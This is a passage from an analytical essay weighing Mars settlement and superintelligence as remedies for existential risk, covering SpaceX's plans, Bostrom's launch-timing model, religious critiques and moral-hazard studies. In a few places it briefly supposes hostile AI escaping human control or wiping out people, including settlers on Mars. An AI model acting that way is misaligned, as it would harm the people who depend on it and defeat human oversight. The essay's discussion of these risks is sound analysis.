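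A nuclear war on Earth might not spread to Mars, but if the settlers' home governments were fighting it, they could attack each other's launch sites or settlements. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022), a proposal to store civilization's knowledge on the Moon, recommended making the project international so that it would be less vulnerable in a conflict between great powers. A self-sufficient colony would probably survive the war, while one that still needed supplies from Earth would slowly run out of them. The war would probably leave survivors on Earth too, in which case humanity would continue even without the colony, although the settlers might help to rebuild.

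Distance would help quarantine a Mars colony from a pandemic on Earth. The trip takes about six months, so most infections would cause symptoms on the way, and an independent colony could turn ships away for years. Someone could still carry a pathogen there on purpose, or engineer one that causes no symptoms until after arrival. Of the dangers that people create, a colony would probably help most against pandemics, but a well-supplied island or Antarctic base could offer much of the same protection for far less money.

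Climate change on Earth would not affect a colony on another planet, but it gives little reason to found one. A much hotter Earth would still have air, water and full gravity, and anyone who can grow food in a sealed dome on Mars could grow it more easily in a greenhouse in Canada. Turyshev also distinguishes a refuge from an evacuation. A colony of a million people might keep the species going, but it could not take in hundreds of millions whose homes had become too hot or too dry.

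The argument is weakest for hostile AI. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, discussed AI with Musk while visiting SpaceX's factory in 2012, but accounts of their conversation differ. In the New York Times version, which Gizmodo retold, Musk said he wanted to colonize Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers, and Hassabis replied that the plan could succeed only if superintelligent machines did not follow the settlers and wipe them out there too. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, gave a milder account that doesn't mention machines following people to Mars. In it, Musk named a world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilization as dangers, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk was silent for almost a minute, then decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.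 Hassabis himself, quoted by Fanatical Futurist (2025), said Musk wanted Mars "as a backup planet" and had probably not thought much about AI by then.

Hassabis's objection is a good one, whatever his exact words were. A radio signal reaches Mars in minutes, and a superintelligence that wanted resources would have reasons to go there. It might not even need to travel, because settlers would rely on software and robots for air, power and repairs, probably more than anyone on Earth does. According to NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?*, SpaceX's proposed city on the Moon will use AI from Musk's company xAI and robots that build with little human help. If those systems turned against people, the settlers would be in danger sooner than most people on Earth. A colony might still survive a lesser AI disaster, such as an attack by terrorists who had used AI to design a virus.

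Musk continued to treat space as a refuge from AI. In 2017, one of his reasons for settling space was to have a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity, according to Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017). In 2023, he told Isaacson that machines might escape human control sooner than expected, then said getting to Mars was "now far more pressing".

A colony can be much less useful as insurance if it shares a danger with Earth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something kills everyone on Earth in the next century, and that hostile AI accounts for six of those ten percentage points, roughly its share in Toby Ord's estimates. Suppose also that an independent colony already exists, with a 90% chance of surviving the other disasters but only a 10% chance of surviving hostile AI.

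| What kills everyone on Earth | Chance | Chance that the colony survives | Extinction risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI | 6% | 10% | 0.6 points |
| Everything else | 4% | 90% | 3.6 points |
| Total | 10% | 42% on average | 4.2 points |

If the colony had a 90% chance of surviving every danger, it would remove 9 points of risk. Because it shares one danger with Earth, it would remove only 4.2. If it also needed 60 years to become independent, and the risk were spread evenly over the century, it would remove only about 1.7. Safety work that cut the risk from AI by a third from the start would remove 2 points and would also save the people on Earth.

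Turyshev's general rule is that a colony that costs more than an alternative on Earth is better insurance only if it is also more likely to save the species. The colony in the table would save the species in 42% of cases, so it would be worse insurance than a cheaper programme on Earth that prevented half of all extinctions. But a colony more likely to survive could be worth its extra cost. Turyshev supposed that this extra cost was a thousandth of the value of avoiding extinction, and that the alternative again prevented half of all extinctions. A colony with a 90% chance of surviving would then be worth the money if the chance of losing everyone on Earth was above 0.25%. If the colony had a 60% chance of surviving, the risk on Earth would have to be above 1%.

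### Biology, politics and the difficulty of Mars

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, started out as enthusiasts but became sceptics while working on their book *A City on Mars* (2023). They pointed out that nobody has carried a pregnancy or raised a child in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's, so nobody knows whether a colony could replace its own population. Three years later Turyshev also found that pregnancy, child development and later fertility were all unresolved. In one experiment on mice, the lowest simulated gravity that preserved certain measures of muscle was 67% of Earth's. That result is not encouraging, though it doesn't set a limit for humans. Supporters can answer that biologists should do the experiments, and that O'Neill's design could avoid the problem. Turyshev calculated that a habitat with a radius of 224 metres would provide Earth's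 gravity if it turned twice a minute.

The Weinersmiths also worried about law and conflict. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space but leaves it unclear who may use the resources there. The Moon has only a few small areas with ice or nearly constant sunlight, and nuclear-armed rivals might race to occupy them. Settlement could then raise the risk of war on Earth, one of the dangers it is meant to insure against. Optimists point to Antarctica, where countries with rival claims have kept the peace by treaty since 1961. The Weinersmiths object more to the timing of settlement than to the goal, and would prefer to resolve the scientific and legal questions first and then go in large numbers.

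Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, objects to the goal of settling other planets. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he argued that space enthusiasts forget the military side of spaceflight, whose most important product so far is the long-range nuclear missile. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Settlements on different worlds would grow apart, with no government over them all, and might fight with weapons able to wreck a planet. If Deudney is right, a colony could make extinction more likely. Asteroids would be poor weapons, because they would take years to arrive and the target could see them coming, but this doesn't answer his wider point about rival worlds. Both the danger he foresees and the insurance against extinction depend on large, independent settlements.

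Martin Rees, Britain's former Astronomer Royal, thinks Earth is the easier place to protect. In *On the Future* (2018) he called it a dangerous delusion to see space as an escape from Earth's problems, and wrote that nowhere else in the solar system is as mild as even Antarctica or the top of Everest. He thinks dealing with climate change would be easy compared with making Mars habitable. Turyshev's figures for the Martian atmosphere support his view. Engineers adding a trillion kilograms of gas every year would need about 3,900 years to raise the pressure by one millibar. Air pressure at sea level on Earth is about 1,013 millibars.

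Settlement advocates reply that society can settle other planets and protect Earth, just as people buy both fire insurance and smoke alarms. Musk has suggested spending only about 1% of society's resources on Mars. This is a fair answer to the objection that a colony must come at Earth's expense, though the hope of rescue might weaken efforts to protect Earth even if the spending didn't. But it doesn't show that Mars is a good use of the 1%. Stocked shelters on Earth, where there is already air to breathe, would also be insurance.

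Becker doubts that either plan can work. Mars has weak gravity, high radiation, almost no air and poisonous soil, and he thinks Bezos's stations would fail for similar reasons. In interviews he has added that Earth was a better home than Mars even after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, since some mammals survived it and none could live unprotected on Mars. Supporters claim only that people could live on Mars in sealed habitats, so this comparison is weaker evidence against feasibility than it seems, though it is a stronger argument against choosing Mars as a refuge.

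Turyshev treats settlement as a serious engineering problem and is more hopeful than Becker but much less hopeful than Musk. A NASA instrument on Mars has made oxygen from the atmosphere, but 1,000 people would breathe about 2,900 times as much as it produced at its best. Turyshev considers a first human expedition within 10 to 20 years optimistic but possible, and expects lasting occupation and industry to take decades more. Nobody can yet say when a population could live there without Earth. Such a colony may well be possible, but it is unlikely to be ready in time for a danger that many AI researchers expect within a few decades.

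### SpaceX's plans since it absorbed xAI

About a week after SpaceX took over xAI on February 2, 2026, Musk announced on X that the company would now give priority to "a self-growing city on the Moon" over one on Mars. He thought this could take less than ten years, against more than 20 for Mars, because ships can leave for the Moon every ten days but for Mars only every 26 months. He expected work on a Mars city to start in five to seven years. Early in 2025 he had called the Moon "a distraction", and that May he still hoped to land an uncrewed Starship, the company's giant new rocket, on Mars by late 2026, according to CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead* (2026). His overriding priority was still "securing the future of civilization", which he thought could be done faster on the Moon. But the Moon would be a worse refuge in some ways, because it is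 easier to attack than Mars and has less than half the gravity.

SpaceX made its case to investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed on June 1, before it sold shares to the public. It argued that life on one planet exposes humanity to existential threats, so spreading out would provide "species-level redundancy". "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs," the company wrote. It described a base on the Moon as a stepping stone to a civilization on Mars.

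SpaceX now ties this story to AI in two ways. It expects AI to speed up space exploration, and it argues that AI needs more electricity than Earth's power grids can easily supply. It therefore wants to put data centres in orbit, where it says solar panels can generate more than five times as much energy per unit of area as on the ground. It says a base on the Moon would allow AI computing to grow even faster. In the passage of its prospectus on why the mission matters now, SpaceX writes that AI "intensifies the urgency", by which it means these opportunities and the demand for power. It does not mention in that passage Musk's older reason for hurrying, that AI might destroy civilization on Earth.

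Most of SpaceX's investment goes to AI. In the first quarter of 2026 the company made capital investments of $7.7 billion in AI and $1.05 billion in its space segment, and spent another $930 million on Starship research. By the third quarter its AI business, now called Super Intelligence, brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.58 billion in revenue, according to *SpaceX-Aktie* (2026). Much of that came from renting computing power to other AI companies, including Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. Teslarati's *Elon Musk calls Earth's data centers “peanuts”* (2026) reported that SpaceX plans to operate up to a million AI satellites and to start launching them as soon as late 2027. For now SpaceX is mainly building data centres, though an optimist could see this as a way to pay for settling Mars.

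Musk has a personal financial reason to pursue a Mars settlement. He can collect an award of a billion shares only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent Mars colony with at least a million inhabitants, according to *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026), a press report on the original prospectus. The reported condition does not require the colony to be self-sufficient, so Musk could earn the shares with a colony that depends on imports from Earth and would not insure the species against extinction. SpaceX has also warned investors that settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable (RTÉ, 2026). Companies routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence that SpaceX privately doubts the plan.

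The public targets remain ambitious. In July Musk hoped to take up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, though he admitted that this was an outrageous number when only about a dozen people had ever been there (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). By October Starship had reached orbit but still had "major capabilities to demonstrate" before it could fly full missions to the Moon or Mars (Jones, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*). SpaceX planned to catch both the booster and the upper stage on a November flight, which nobody had done with an orbital rocket. Musk called this "the critical breakthrough needed to make life multiplanetary" (Teslarati, 2026, *SpaceX will perform Starship double catch attempt with Flight 15*). Full reuse would make it much cheaper to send people and cargo, but Turyshev cautions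 that cheaper deliveries don't make a settlement self-sufficient.

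## The case for superintelligence as the remedy for other dangers

The rescue story about AI is more ambitious than the one about a Mars colony, which would leave Earth's dangers as they were. In the AI story, superintelligence would remove those dangers by curing diseases, ending poverty, repairing the climate and helping governments avoid wars. On this view, people die every year whom superintelligence would have saved, and anyone who wants to slow AI down has a moral duty to justify those deaths.

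### A century of progress in a decade

The most carefully argued version is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", whose members would do everything human biologists do, including designing experiments, directing laboratory robots and inventing new methods. He expects them to make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

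He bases that number on how biology has advanced. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Scientists could have made many of them sooner. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a tool for editing genes. He concludes that enough clever researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast.

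The example is weaker than it looks, because much of the delay went into laboratory work that intelligence alone might not have replaced. Biologists noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987 but did not show by experiment that they worked as an immune system until 2007. Amodei allows for some of this and doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments can't start until others finish. He is more hopeful about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, in about nine months.

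Amodei is less sure that AI can end poverty, because corruption and weak institutions are obstacles. He also sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, so his version of the rescue story applies much better to disease than to war.

Sam Altman of OpenAI makes bigger promises with less explanation. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) reported that he foresaw "massive prosperity" in an essay that September, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI's CEO vision of humanity's AI-powered glorious future* highlighted his list of coming triumphs, which included "fixing the climate" and discovering all of physics. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) gave more of a reason, arguing that ideas and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that with plenty of both, "and good governance", people could in theory have anything else. He put good governance in parentheses,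 though it is a large condition. He also wanted developers to solve the problem of alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 he was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about what comes after superintelligence.

In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on the website of his firm, a16z. He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". He called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", as Fortune (2023) reported.

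Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, applied the idea to climate policy. On October 1, 2024, he spoke at an energy summit held by a think tank that he funds, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. An interviewer asked whether the world could meet AI's energy demand without giving up its climate goals. Schmidt replied that the world would miss those goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI, according to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*. The Disconnect article described his answer as an excuse for the technology industry's rising emissions. Google's emissions grew by 48% between 2019 and 2023, largely because of its data centres.

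Schmidt may well be right that the world will miss its goals, but each extra tonne of carbon dioxide still adds to the warming. If the obstacle is poor organisation, as he says, more capable AI would not address it. Engineers already know how to build cheap solar panels and wind turbines, and the delays often come from permits, power lines and politics. The best reply, based on Alvin Weinberg's argument for technological fixes, is that AI might invent an energy source so cheap that nobody would need persuading to use it. Rehak lists AI as a "sustainability game-changer" among the newer narratives about the technology, and so far this narrative is mostly a forecast.

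### What AI has done for science so far

Some evidence supports this hope. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, a task that used to take months or years in the laboratory. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei treats AlphaFold as a proof of principle, though he grants that it is a narrow tool.

AI has also begun to produce possible medicines. In 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. It had used AI to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while patients on a placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients, and fewer than 20 took that dose. The same year, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology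 used AI to design two new antibiotics that worked against drug-resistant infections in mice, though most drugs that work in mice later fail in people.

Results relevant to the climate have been more mixed. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that it had predicted 2.2 million crystals, some of which might lead to better batteries or solar cells. The next year, materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence that any were at once new, credible and useful.

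AI has advanced faster in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer in seconds. By January 2026 AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Medical answers take longer to check. Researchers who want to know whether a drug slows ageing may have to wait for people to age, unless they can find a reliable early sign that it works.

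Saving lives also requires getting treatments to the people who need them. Nearly five million children under five still die each year, many from causes that doctors have known how to prevent or treat for decades. Amodei concedes that many existing treatments haven't reached everyone who needs them, and wrote that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched developed countries and did little for the rest. Money could already prevent some of the deaths that optimists attribute to delaying AI.

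### Why delay might cost lives

The argument against delay is that people are dying of causes that a superintelligence would remove soon after it arrived, so delaying AI would delay the cure, and nothing else would save the people who die in the meantime. It also assumes that building AI sooner would not kill more people than it saved. Andreessen's charge of murder depends on that assumption. Regulators who hold back a new drug for testing also let some patients die, yet few people call them murderers, because untested drugs kill too.

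Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tried to supply the missing calculation. The paper surprised many readers because his 2014 book had done much to spread fear of extinction by AI. He still thinks the danger is real, but he notes that about 170,000 people die every day and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a risky operation and a slow decline. He rejects comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

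His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

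(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That threshold comes almost entirely from the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%. The model also gives the 1,300th year of life the same value as the next one. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. His later models account for this caution, for a preference for earlier benefits, and for the chance that AI becomes safer during a delay. The best delay is longer in these models, but for most of the starting risks he considers, it is still only months or a few years.

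Bostrom also claims that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues what people want, could advise governments on the likely consequences of their decisions, help them avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. This claim matters more for ranking the global risks because, if it is true, AI would be a danger that reduces the other dangers, and the right comparison would be between the total risk with AI and the total risk without it.

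### When going faster lowers the total risk

Suppose the world can launch a superintelligence now or wait ten years while researchers make it safer. Suppose also that a bad launch kills everyone and a good launch ends all other existential risks. Toby Ord's estimates imply a roughly 7% chance that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe this century, or about 0.08% a year. The other numbers in the table are invented.

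| Other existential risk per year | AI risk, launch now | AI risk after ten years | Total risk, launch now | Total risk, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5.8% |
| 0.08% | 10% | 9.5% | 10% | 10.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 14.1% |
| 1% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 18.6% |

Under Ord's estimate of the other dangers, waiting is safer if ten years of safety work halves the risk from AI, because the delay removes five percentage points of AI risk and adds less than one from the other dangers. If the work achieves almost nothing, going faster is slightly safer. If the other dangers instead carry a 1% chance of extinction each year, going faster is safer even if safety work halves the risk from AI. But even at that rate, waiting is safer if the AI starts out very unsafe and researchers can improve it quickly.

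*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a general rule for when to delay launching AGI. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the extra safety work raises the chance of a good launch by a larger proportion than the year's other dangers lower the chance of surviving until then. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational, and noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

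On Ord's numbers, however, a ten-year delay needs to lower the risk from AI only slightly, from 10% to below about 9.3%, to make extinction less likely. Other existential risks are therefore a weak reason to hurry, unless they are much higher than Ord thinks or safety research is nearly useless. They are an even weaker reason if a good superintelligence would reduce them without ending them. Developing superintelligence could also raise these risks. Bostrom warns that systems just short of it might spread the ability to make biological weapons or help to set off a major war. He takes this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist, but it is also a reason to build up defences before they do.

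The case for speed is much stronger if ordinary deaths count too. At 170,000 a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait. In the first row of the table, waiting lowers the risk of a bad launch by five percentage points, which saves 400 million of today's 8 billion people in expectation. If superintelligence would have prevented every ordinary death from its first day, launching now would lead to fewer expected deaths among people alive today, even though it raises the chance of extinction from 5.8% to 10%. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about speed, depending on whether they care more about saving people alive today or about humanity's survival.

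### Whose lives, and whose decision

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who already exist. In a note at the start of the online version, he writes that he had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but left that for future work that "might never get done". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström responded furiously in *Full speed ahead!*, complaining that Bostrom had built much of his reputation on the importance of future generations and then left them out when they would have changed the answer. On the forum LessWrong, one critic of Bostrom's paper predicted that people would quote its surgery metaphor in support of acceleration and forget the assumptions behind it.

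Häggström also argued that nobody should take such a gamble without consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks most people would refuse even a small chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. The comparison with surgery fails because a company that launches an unsafe superintelligence risks everyone's life, unlike a patient who risks only their own by accepting a dangerous operation.

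Bostrom shows that people's interests conflict, though he does not discuss consent. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch of superintelligence and less time to wait for a safer one. A worldwide vote would let healthy people decide for the dying, which is uncomfortable, but letting a few executives decide for everybody is worse.

In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best course for people alive today is to develop superintelligence quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He cautions that this result is not by itself a policy recommendation, because the model leaves out too much. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the real system to study, with the largest gains in the first weeks or months. A pause before that point might waste time or push development into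 secret or military programmes. He notes that intense competition may make it hard to slow down much before the technology is ready. But the pause the model favours may be even harder to achieve, because a company that had just built such a valuable system would face at least as much pressure not to pause.

### A story of salvation

The account sounds like religion to many critics. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that hopes for technology have been religious for about a thousand years. In the Middle Ages, some Christian thinkers came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall. Noble traced that hope through modern work on nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. He thought it led engineers to neglect ordinary human needs in pursuit of transcendence.

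In the 2008 article *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that human minds would live on in machines, with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. He found in both a discontent with the present world and an expectation of a perfect one, where the faithful would live in purified bodies. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, evolution or technological progress brings about the perfect world instead of God.

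Recent writers have extended the comparison to today's companies. *Machina Deus*, a blog essay on Continuations, argues that Amodei's essay, for all its numbers and footnotes, expresses a longing for a godlike ruler. It describes a hope that AI will cool the planet, make people immortal and bring peace, although Amodei did not promise peace. The religious language is more explicit in Andreessen's manifesto, where he announced that he had come "to bring the good news", which is what the word "gospel" means.

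Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, the philosopher who criticised longtermism in similar terms, looked at more recent origins. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they used an acronym to group seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and the other movements add goals such as merging with machines, spreading through space or calculating how to do the most good. Gebru and Torres argued that these ideas drive the race to build AGI and descend in part from the twentieth-century eugenics movement. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) described a similar "techno-utopian complex". In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker, a critic of the plans for Mars, called the shared outlook an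 ideology of technological salvation. He argued that it reduces every problem to a technical one, suits the business interests of the people who hold it and offers them an escape from death.

Grouping the movements together hides their sharp disagreement about how fast to develop AI. Many effective altruists want to slow it down, while Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas of the enemy. A patient may also hope that AI will cure her cancer without belonging to any of the seven movements.

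A story's resemblance to religion doesn't show that it is false. Thelot (2026) argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that warnings about AI matter less for policy because writing about AI shares with Christian prophecy a fallen world, a warning, a time of trials and a final paradise. But the Book of Revelation describes a great burning star falling from heaven, and astronomers still have good reason to track asteroids. Healing the sick is also a religious hope, and vaccines have partly fulfilled it.

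Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. That record is a good reason to distrust people who claim to know the date, but it is much less relevant to arguments based on evidence. The list also could not have included a correct prediction, because no one would have survived to record it. People on opposite sides of the AI debate use the comparison with religion against each other, which also suggests that it settles little. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on the risks of AI, objected to the quasi-religious language of people who predict doom. Häggström replied by asking how anyone could discuss a country of geniuses in a datacentre without sounding like science fiction.

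The resemblance to religion does affect how much we can infer from people's belief in superintelligence. If a promise of eternal life would attract people whether or not it was true, the number and enthusiasm of its supporters are poor evidence for it. That is a reason to check their arguments more carefully, as some critics do. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a definite task but can't properly test one meant to do everything. Grba doubts that companies would share the benefits with all of humanity. These objections are serious, and they don't depend on the resemblance to religion.

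### Whether hope of rescue weakens other efforts

Even a true rescue story could do harm if it led people to relax too early. Schmidt's remark suggests that if AI is going to solve climate change, there is less reason to limit emissions now. Relaxing for that reason would be moral hazard, which psychologists have tested for with other possible remedies for climate change.

One is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) described it to some of their more than 650 German participants, then gave everyone a chance to buy real carbon offsets. Those who had heard about the technology bought more offsets than those who hadn't, the opposite of what would be expected if the news had made them complacent. A likely explanation is that the idea alarmed them and made climate change seem more serious.

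In an experiment on nearly 1,000 Americans, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found that learning about removing carbon dioxide from the air made climate change seem less threatening, and that people who felt less threatened supported cuts in emissions less. The effect on support was indirect and small. Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019) found that the effect of a technological rescue can depend on how it is described. When they presented geoengineering as a major solution, Americans worried less about climate change and supported cutting emissions less. Presenting it as a small part of a larger solution avoided this. Presenting it as a potential disaster also lowered support for cutting emissions, apparently for other reasons.

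Altman and Schmidt describe AI as a major solution, so Raimi's experiment gives some reason for concern. The reassuring German result is harder to apply here because AI is a more attractive remedy than a haze of particles in the sky.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran the closest test with AI itself in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,142 people to represent the US population. One group read that AI saves energy and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels, another read that AI uses as much electricity as whole countries, and a control group read nothing. Each message came from a scientist for half of its readers and from a journalist for the other half.

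The messages clearly changed beliefs. On a scale from −100 to 100 for AI's effect on the environment, the control group averaged 8.5. The hopeful message raised the score by about 21 points and the gloomy one lowered it by 29. Who delivered the message made almost no difference. The table shows the messages' effects on support for two policies, on scales of the same length.

| Policy | Effect of hopeful message | Effect of gloomy message |
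|---|---|---|
| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The evidence that hopeful messages reduced support for regulation is weaker than Brodeur and colleagues' summary suggests. The combined effect missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069), although the effect of the journalist's version alone passed it. The large effect on subsidies is more solid but less surprising, since the hopeful text was about saving energy in buildings and the subsidy was for the same purpose. The gloomy message had wider effects, making people more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity in general, while the hopeful message brought no matching rise in optimism.

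The experiment shows that a short text about AI as an environmental helper can increase support for AI. Brodeur and colleagues did not ask whether readers worried less about climate change or became less willing to cut emissions, so the experiment does not show moral hazard. A reader could start to like AI-run thermostats and still be just as determined to close coal plants.

A better test would randomly assign people to read that AI will solve climate change, that AI will help a little, or nothing about AI. Researchers would measure how likely the readers thought severe warming was, how much it worried them, and how they divided real money between climate charities and other causes. They would repeat these measurements some weeks later, since the effect of a single text often fades. The same design would work for a story about settling Mars, if researchers measured how much money readers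 gave to preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Moral hazard would show up as less worry about the danger the rescue was supposed to remove, or less money for preventing it.

Surveys of the public could still miss the people whose decisions matter most. If a few executives and ministers delay cutting emissions because they expect AI to do it for them, the effect could be large even if ordinary readers never change their minds. Researchers could compare companies' climate targets and spending before and after promises that AI will cut emissions. But they would have to separate the effect of hope from the effect of needing more electricity, perhaps by comparing companies whose energy use had grown equally fast but whose leaders expected different things from AI.

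## The case that extinction stories distract from other dangers

Hope of rescue could make people relax and do less about other dangers. Critics of extinction warnings think alarm can do similar damage, because people preoccupied with the end of humanity may neglect the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the philosopher Huw Price quotes in *Big bang, low bar*, made this distraction argument in its title, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

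### The critics' case

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender described harms that AI already causes. Police make wrongful arrests, automated systems discriminate in housing, criminal justice and health care, and some employers use management software that cheats workers out of wages. Many of the contractors who label disturbing material so that chatbots won't repeat it find the work traumatic. These harms have identifiable victims. Hanna and Bender complained that the AI executives who made voluntary promises to President Biden in 2023 hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasizing such harms.

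Several of the critics had studied AI's harms for years before ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, string words together by probability without understanding them and absorb the prejudices in their training text. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

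The four researchers replied to the letter three days after it appeared, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They wrote that it addressed none of the harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media were polluting public information, and power was becoming concentrated. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and clearly label synthetic media, and they wanted gig workers, migrants and artists to have a say. Their claim that the letter ignored current harms was slightly unfair, since it had asked for legal liability for harm caused by AI and for ways to identify synthetic media. They acknowledged the request about synthetic media, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed it.

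Their reply also argued that describing a program as a mind makes people trust its output too much and hides who is responsible for it. This argument doesn't depend on how much attention people have to spare. If a newspaper reports that AI may deceive us, it presents a machine as the culprit instead of a company that a court could fine for selling the system without proper testing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, suggests that such language may make speculative dangers feel more vivid, but notes that nobody has established how much it contributes. Many extinction warnings do blame people, though, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title implies that the builders would be at fault.

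O'Sullivan's essay in the magazine Noema, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds an argument about what he calls the "manufacture of inevitability". Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. O'Sullivan thinks this timeframe is convenient because it is close enough to justify huge investments now but too distant for anyone to hold the forecasters to account. In his account, investors and young researchers follow the prediction, which draws money and talent away from other approaches to AI and starts to make the prediction come true. People then debate how to control the machine instead of whether anyone should build it. His history of missed forecasts fits the twentieth century better than recent years, when many forecasters have underestimated AI. But his argument about money could still be right, since investment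 can make a technology arrive sooner even if the original forecast was unreasonable.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found that stories on every side of the debate narrow the range of policies that people discuss. They compared a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, with Marc Andreessen's manifesto and a statement of research philosophy from DAIR, looking for "sociotechnical imaginaries", or shared visions of the future that guide what institutions fund and regulate. In their view, people who fear extinction push for centralised control, enthusiasts like Andreessen reject regulation, and some scholars of present harms treat the damage as so deeply rooted that reform seems futile. This is a useful warning to critics of extinction stories, whose own stories could also discourage action. But Oldenburg and Papyshev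 analysed only one text from each group and did not trace any of them to a policy.

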